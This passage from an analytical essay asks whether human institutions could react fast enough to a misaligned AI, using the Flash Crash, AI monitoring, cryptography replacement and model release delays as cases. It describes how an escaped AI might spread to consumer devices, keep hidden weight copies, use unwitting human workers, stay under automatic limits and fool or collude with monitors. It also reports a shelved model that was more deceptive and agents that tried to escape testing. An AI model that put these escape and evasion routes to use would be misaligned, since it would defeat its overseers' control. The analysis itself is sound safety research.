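Growth at that rate is about 26% a day. The number of infected devices would fall if defenders cleaned more than about 21% of them each day, while cleaning only 15% would just slow the growth. Although two months is a long time for a computer program, it is a short time for repairing millions of televisions that belong to different people.

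A model small enough to run on a television box is not a superintelligence. In one of Anthropic's experiments, it took 15 of the boxes together to run a single small model. The systems most likely to outwit people will probably need large numbers of specialised chips, at least at first, and those chips sit in data centres whose owners pay for the electricity and can enter the building. Moving to small devices would therefore make an AI harder to find and switch off, but also weaker. Rented computers are a possible compromise, as Karnofsky suggested, if the AI can pay for them and pass as an ordinary customer.

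More efficient software would get round this by letting a stronger system run on weaker machines. An escaped AI could also store copies of its weights in many places and wait. A stored copy does nothing by itself, but people could never be sure that they had found the last one, and anyone with enough chips could start it again. The same is already true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. In AISI's tests in 2025, these models were six to ten months behind the best ones. The gap later narrowed, but the institute warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the big jumps of spring 2026.

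### From computers to factories and weapons

An AI in a data centre depends on people who supply electricity, repair the cooling and make replacement chips. It might be able to damage such systems long before it could run them. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed another of AISI's simulations, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. A single command can stop a pump, but keeping a power station running for a year takes fuel, spare parts and people with tools. An AI that could only do damage might use that as a threat, but if it carried out the threat against the electricity grid, it could shut itself down.

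A superintelligent AI could act most quickly in the physical world through people. An electrician who receives a plausible work order and a normal fee has no reason to ask who wrote it, so a small job might take a day. A long conspiracy is much riskier. If each helper had a 1% chance each month of becoming suspicious and reporting the project, five helpers would keep a two-month project secret about 90% of the time, but 50 helpers would keep a one-year project secret less than 1% of the time. The AI would do better with an open project that seemed worthwhile, such as a company building data centres, because the staff would have nothing to report.

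Money can move in seconds, but it buys only what someone is willing to sell, and the buyer has to wait for the supplier to deliver. Rented computing might be available within minutes. Making new chips and building the plants takes years, and Chan and colleagues note that new supply chains for specialised materials take time too. People can also freeze a bank account if they find out whose it is.

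An AI could do without human workers only if it had robots, and those would probably take longest to get. Suppose it started with 10,000 robots able to do skilled repairs and needed ten million, which is about ten doublings. That would take ten years if the robots and their factories doubled every year, or two and a half years if they doubled every three months. The AI in *AI 2027* waits about two and a half years between securing its position and attacking. These estimates could be far too high if a superintelligence found a way to build with very small self-copying machines, as MIRI expects, but nobody has built such machines.

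Weapons are somewhat different because armies already have them. If an army had put an AI in charge of its drones, the AI could use them immediately. Without that authority, it would have to forge orders, deceive officers or break into the systems. Either way, somebody would have to refuel and repair the drones. A biological weapon needs much less support. As Chan and colleagues observe, a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. An AI that still needed electricians would have a strong reason not to release a virus that might kill them.

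Needing human workers would delay an AI's attack on people much more than it would delay people's loss of control, as in *AI 2027*. Some of those workers could stop the AI sooner than others. If 10% of its chips failed each year and chipmakers refused to replace them, about half would still be working after six and a half years. Staff at a data centre could stop it within minutes by cutting the power, but only if they knew it was there and it wasn't running at any other site.

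## Whether human institutions are too slow to respond

A technician can cut the power to a data centre in minutes, but a parliament may need years to pass a law on when technicians must do so. So whether people respond too slowly depends on who has to act and how much they decided in advance. The popular version of this premise, that machines evolve faster than social structures, draws on a century of writing about technology and society, most of it about much slower changes.

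### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* credits the American sociologist William Ogburn with the first systematic account of cultural lag, published in 1922. Ogburn hypothesized that an innovation in one part of a culture, usually in science or technology, creates a need for adjustment in another part. The lag is the time between the innovation and the adjustment. Ogburn tested the idea on industrial accidents. Factory machinery had injured workers for decades before the 1910s, when most American states passed laws that compensated them without requiring proof that the employer was at fault.

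*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that the hypothesis was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, although critics called it subjective. Nobody can measure a lag without first deciding which adjustment was due, and when. For example, someone will find that the law on workplace accidents lagged by decades if they think employers should always have paid for them, but will find no lag if they think the old law was fair. People who say the law is ten years behind AI are likewise judging what the law should be.

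David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that makes such lags hard to avoid. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive, as happened with cars in cities. A misaligned AI would make the dilemma worse, because it might deliberately make itself harder to change.

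Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than legislatures and courts can revise the rules. This idea resembles the argument from speed. The law has lagged behind cars and the internet for most of their history, yet governments can still regulate both. A lag ends human control only if it gives the AI enough time to reach a position that humans can't reverse.

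### Acting without evolving

Institutions change slowly, by trial and error, but they can act quickly by using powers they already have. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, without needing a new law, three days after one of the aircraft crashed in Ethiopia. However, it had let the aircraft keep flying after a similar crash in Indonesia more than four months earlier, so it acted quickly only once officials had decided that they needed to.

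Some delays come from procedure and have little to do with how fast people think. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that during the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. They suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If so, changing the rule before the pandemic could have saved up to two weeks.

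Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation for an intelligence explosion, because progress would outpace normal policymaking. Governments would write emergency plans in advance and carry them out as evidence emerged. One option is a procedure, agreed with data centre operators, for pausing particular AI research workloads. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. Legal checks can reduce that danger, but a government that must satisfy a court before each pause will act more slowly.

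Even an emergency power needs someone to decide to use it. If the danger develops in seconds, people have to make the decision beforehand and build it into a machine.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

A well-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices on American stock exchanges collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

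At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders rapidly traded contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold more.

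During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, an automated trading program sold about 35,000 stock-index futures contracts in 13 minutes. The firms that normally buy from sellers and resell to later buyers could not absorb them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days they studied. By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

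At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had set it to act when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carried out none of them. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it did each trading day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner, said the price rose by more than 40 points, nearly 4%, in the three minutes after trading resumed. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the fall.

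The exchange's staff had decided in advance, when they had plenty of time, how to stop a crash, so nobody had to notice this one or call a meeting. This is good evidence that institutions can sometimes act at machine speed.

The safeguard covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from where they had started. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Cancelling actions afterwards would not work for an AI that had copied its weights to computers its operators could not reach.

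Another reason the pause worked is that plenty of people were willing to buy shares at such low prices and needed only a moment to do so. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded that five seconds had worked well that day but could be too short after major news. If operators paused a misaligned AI, the problem would not correct itself, so they would have to use the time to find out what was wrong and fix it.

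Most importantly, the safeguard did not have to stop an adversary that was trying to get past it, although one trader had been trying to deceive other traders. In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who lived in Britain, of manipulation that had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Sarao admitted the allegations in a proposed settlement and pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing" (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them), according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*. The exchange's safeguard stopped the fall in the E-mini within seconds without anyone knowing the cause, but regulators took almost five years to charge Sarao.

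A clever opponent would study the limits and stay inside them. The exchange has since added more, which CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes. Outside American trading hours, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour pauses trading for two minutes, and the price cannot move more than 7% in total. Someone who pushed the price down by 3.4% an hour would avoid the pause. After two hours the price would have fallen by

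1 − 0.966<sup>2</sup> ≈ 6.7%

and it would reach the 7% limit early in the third hour. Several overlapping limits are therefore much harder to evade than one. But all of these limits measure price, and they would not stop someone who wanted to steal the exchange's records. People who set automatic limits on an AI would have the same difficulty, because they would have to guess in advance what a superintelligence might try.

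### What speeds up and what doesn't

People can set limits in advance only for dangers they foresee, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that new dangers will appear in rapid succession. They argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that human decision-making would struggle to keep up.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a world in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. Three months pass between the start of the project to build an atomic bomb and the destruction of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a different and much riskier course.

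MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than human thought, conversation or learning. Many institutions also work to fixed schedules. If everything, including diplomacy, went ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare the uneven acceleration they expect to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would be under more pressure to act.

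This is a convincing reason to expect worse decisions, even if nobody builds a hostile AI. It is a weaker reason to expect that people couldn't make any effective decision. Thirty-one hours is very little time to negotiate with a nuclear power but more than enough to switch off a data centre. The comparison with missile diplomacy fits best if stopping an AI requires rival governments to agree.

The size of the mismatch also depends on the type of danger. Chan and colleagues point out that even in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up defence as well as attack, human procedures could slow the defenders. For example, if engineers need 30 days to repair a software flaw and a hospital installs repairs once a month, each repair waits 15 days on average, making the average total delay 45 days. If AI cuts the engineers' part to an hour, the average delay falls to about 15 days. To reduce it further,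 the hospital would have to install repairs more often or automatically, and accept that a faulty repair might occasionally disrupt its work.

In biology the gap is wider, because vaccines take time to make and deliver. If cases double every week and a vaccine takes 12 weeks to manufacture and distribute, cases could grow about 4,000-fold in the meantime, even if AI designed the vaccine in a day. Cutting the 12 weeks to six would limit the growth to 64-fold. Quarantines could also slow the spread, and factories built in advance could shorten the wait. Chan and colleagues note that the order of discoveries also matters, because AI models that can help someone make a weapon may arrive before adequate safeguards.

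### Using AI to respond to AI

AI could speed up each stage of a response. It can read every record of activity on a network, which no human team could do, and draft a list of options within minutes of an alarm. It may even help people agree. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped groups find common ground in democratic discussions. They also mention a more speculative possibility, brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help significantly, but think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace of good decisions.

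Faster detection doesn't help much if it produces more alarms than people can investigate. Consider a company whose AI agents take ten million actions a day, and a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. The staff receive about 10,000 false alarms daily. If each takes ten minutes to check, the company needs

10,000 × 10 minutes ÷ 8 hours ≈ 208 people

working full-time just to dismiss false alarms. Few companies would pay for that, so they would probably check a sample, raise the threshold or ask another AI to sort the alarms.

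If people ask another AI for help, their response depends on a system they may not be able to trust. Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Adding more monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If one monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and a second, independent one catches 90% of the rest, together they catch 99%. If the second is a copy of the first, it will probably miss the same actions, and the total stays near 90%. If both monitors share the misaligned AI's goals, they may report nothing.

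A company could use an older, less capable model as the monitor, since it is less likely to be plotting and the company's staff have had longer to study it. But a weaker monitor is easier to fool. The company could reduce the damage from an untrustworthy monitor by letting it stop other systems but not start or change anything. Such a monitor could still stay silent about an attack, or raise so many false alarms that the staff switched it off, but it would gain little new access that it could use to attack people itself.

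This arrangement is much like the exchange's five-second pause. People decide in advance what the monitor may stop and for how long, and they take over once it has acted. This gives them a chance against a fast system if the monitor detects the danger and the pause stops every copy of that system.

### Replacing weak cryptography

A discovery in late 2026 shows how long a response can take even when the people who find a problem report it promptly. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in practice. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had already told the American government, and they kept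 their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics chosen to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the official standards for it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible.

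Replacing the old encryption methods will still take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with their most critical systems done sooner. That could still take almost seven months, even though both companies have strong reasons to hurry and unusually good AI tools. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Organisations first have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, and some of their equipment cannot be updated.

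They would be much worse off without a replacement ready. The American standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. It did this because of the threat from quantum computers, but the work also partly prepared the world for a discovery by AI.

The replacement may not be permanent either. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research does not break the standards in practice, but Otto reports that the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", which means building systems so that their owners can change the algorithm without disrupting everything else. This takes effort now but would make each later change quicker.

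Replacing the cryptography will come too late to protect some information. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they had the means. If someone records a message in 2026, new cryptography installed in 2027 won't protect that copy. A sender who needs the message to stay secret for ten years must therefore have the new cryptography before sending it.

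The companies found these weaknesses by looking for them, and they wanted to report them. A misaligned AI that found one could keep it secret, and the years of replacement work would begin only after somebody else discovered it. That might happen soon, since researchers at two companies made discoveries of this kind at around the same time. But an AI that could break into computers in hours would need only a fraction of the time it takes to replace their cryptography.

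### Slowing the AI instead

People can also try to gain time by slowing AI development, and AI companies can do this without waiting for a new law. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

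OpenAI had set standards beforehand, tested the model against them and held back its release. That is a fast and effective response to a flawed product. But holding back a release does little against an AI that tries to escape during testing, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had shown that summer. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the public waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship model.

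Anthropic went further and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said its purpose was to improve security and alignment. In a December reply, *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

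By that estimate, each week Anthropic delays gives the world less than half a day of extra time. This is plausible, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors can keep training their own models. The estimate doesn't count other possible benefits of the delay, such as six more weeks of security work, which could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. But a company acting alone can do little to give governments more time.

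A pause that applied to every leading developer would gain much more, but it would need an agreement between governments. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A year would be fast for international diplomacy, but it could still be too slow if the forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 are right. Countries would then also have to put the framework into practice.

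### Where the time goes

These cases differ mainly in which stage of the response took longest:

| Response | Detecting the problem | Deciding what to do | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-mini trading, 2010 | Almost instant | No time, because the exchange had set the rule earlier | 5 seconds |
| OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident | One day from the agents' takeover of the package store to the first alert | More than three weeks | About three days for nearly all the agents |
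| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | During tests before release | Before the planned October release | Immediate |
| Replacement of weak cryptography | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, with a public warning on 2 December 2026 | Until the first half of 2027 for two companies and 2030 for federal agencies |
| Proposed UN framework | Governments already know of the concern | One year, if they meet the target | Unknown |

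People acted fastest when one organisation controlled the system and had decided in advance when to act. The exchange could stop its own market, and OpenAI could withhold its own model. Cryptography takes longest to replace because millions of owners have to act separately. People would respond faster to a misaligned AI that was still inside one company's data centres than to one that had spread to other people's computers.

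Judging from the table, money spent on faster detection is also sometimes wasted. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had an alarm within a day but then took weeks to decide what it meant. A rule to stop the test after any such alarm until a senior person had investigated would probably have helped more than a better alarm. For cryptography, the most useful improvement would be to make systems easier to update.

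### Whether warning shots help

A visible failure can speed up later responses by persuading people that a danger is real, as the Flash Crash did. Two weeks after the crash, the chair of the SEC said that officials and exchanges were already working on pauses for individual shares, and a six-month trial began in June. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for another five, according to PLANSPONSOR. The regulators were still investigating the crash when the trial began. The SEC and CFTC had published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash, but their full report came out on 30 September, nearly five months after it, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

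Those rules dealt with the kind of failure that regulators had just seen. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of shares that trade like a single share, fell far below the value of the shares they held, and the new safeguards failed to protect investors. People who learn from a warning shot may prepare only for the same event to happen again, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to try something else.

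A warning also has to come early enough. Suppose governments would normally need 15 months to introduce a new safeguard, nine to agree on it and six to install it. A warning shot occurs six months before a dangerous AI begins a four-month attempt to defeat human control, so governments have ten months to respond. At their usual pace, they would be too late. If the warning persuades them to agree in three months, they would finish in nine, just in time. An intelligence explosion would make this harder by shortening the time between the first worrying system and the dangerous one.

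The response to the cryptography findings is encouraging, because companies and governments changed their plans before anyone had reported harm. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay either. But the 737 MAX kept flying after the first crash, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the first alert. In both cases, people had a warning but did not understand how serious it was until later.

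Some warnings may never reach the people who need them. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so the first signs of trouble are likely to appear where outsiders cannot see them. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of internal systems for AI research or do not specify what companies must report. They suggest requiring companies to report incidents involving internal systems and placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations.
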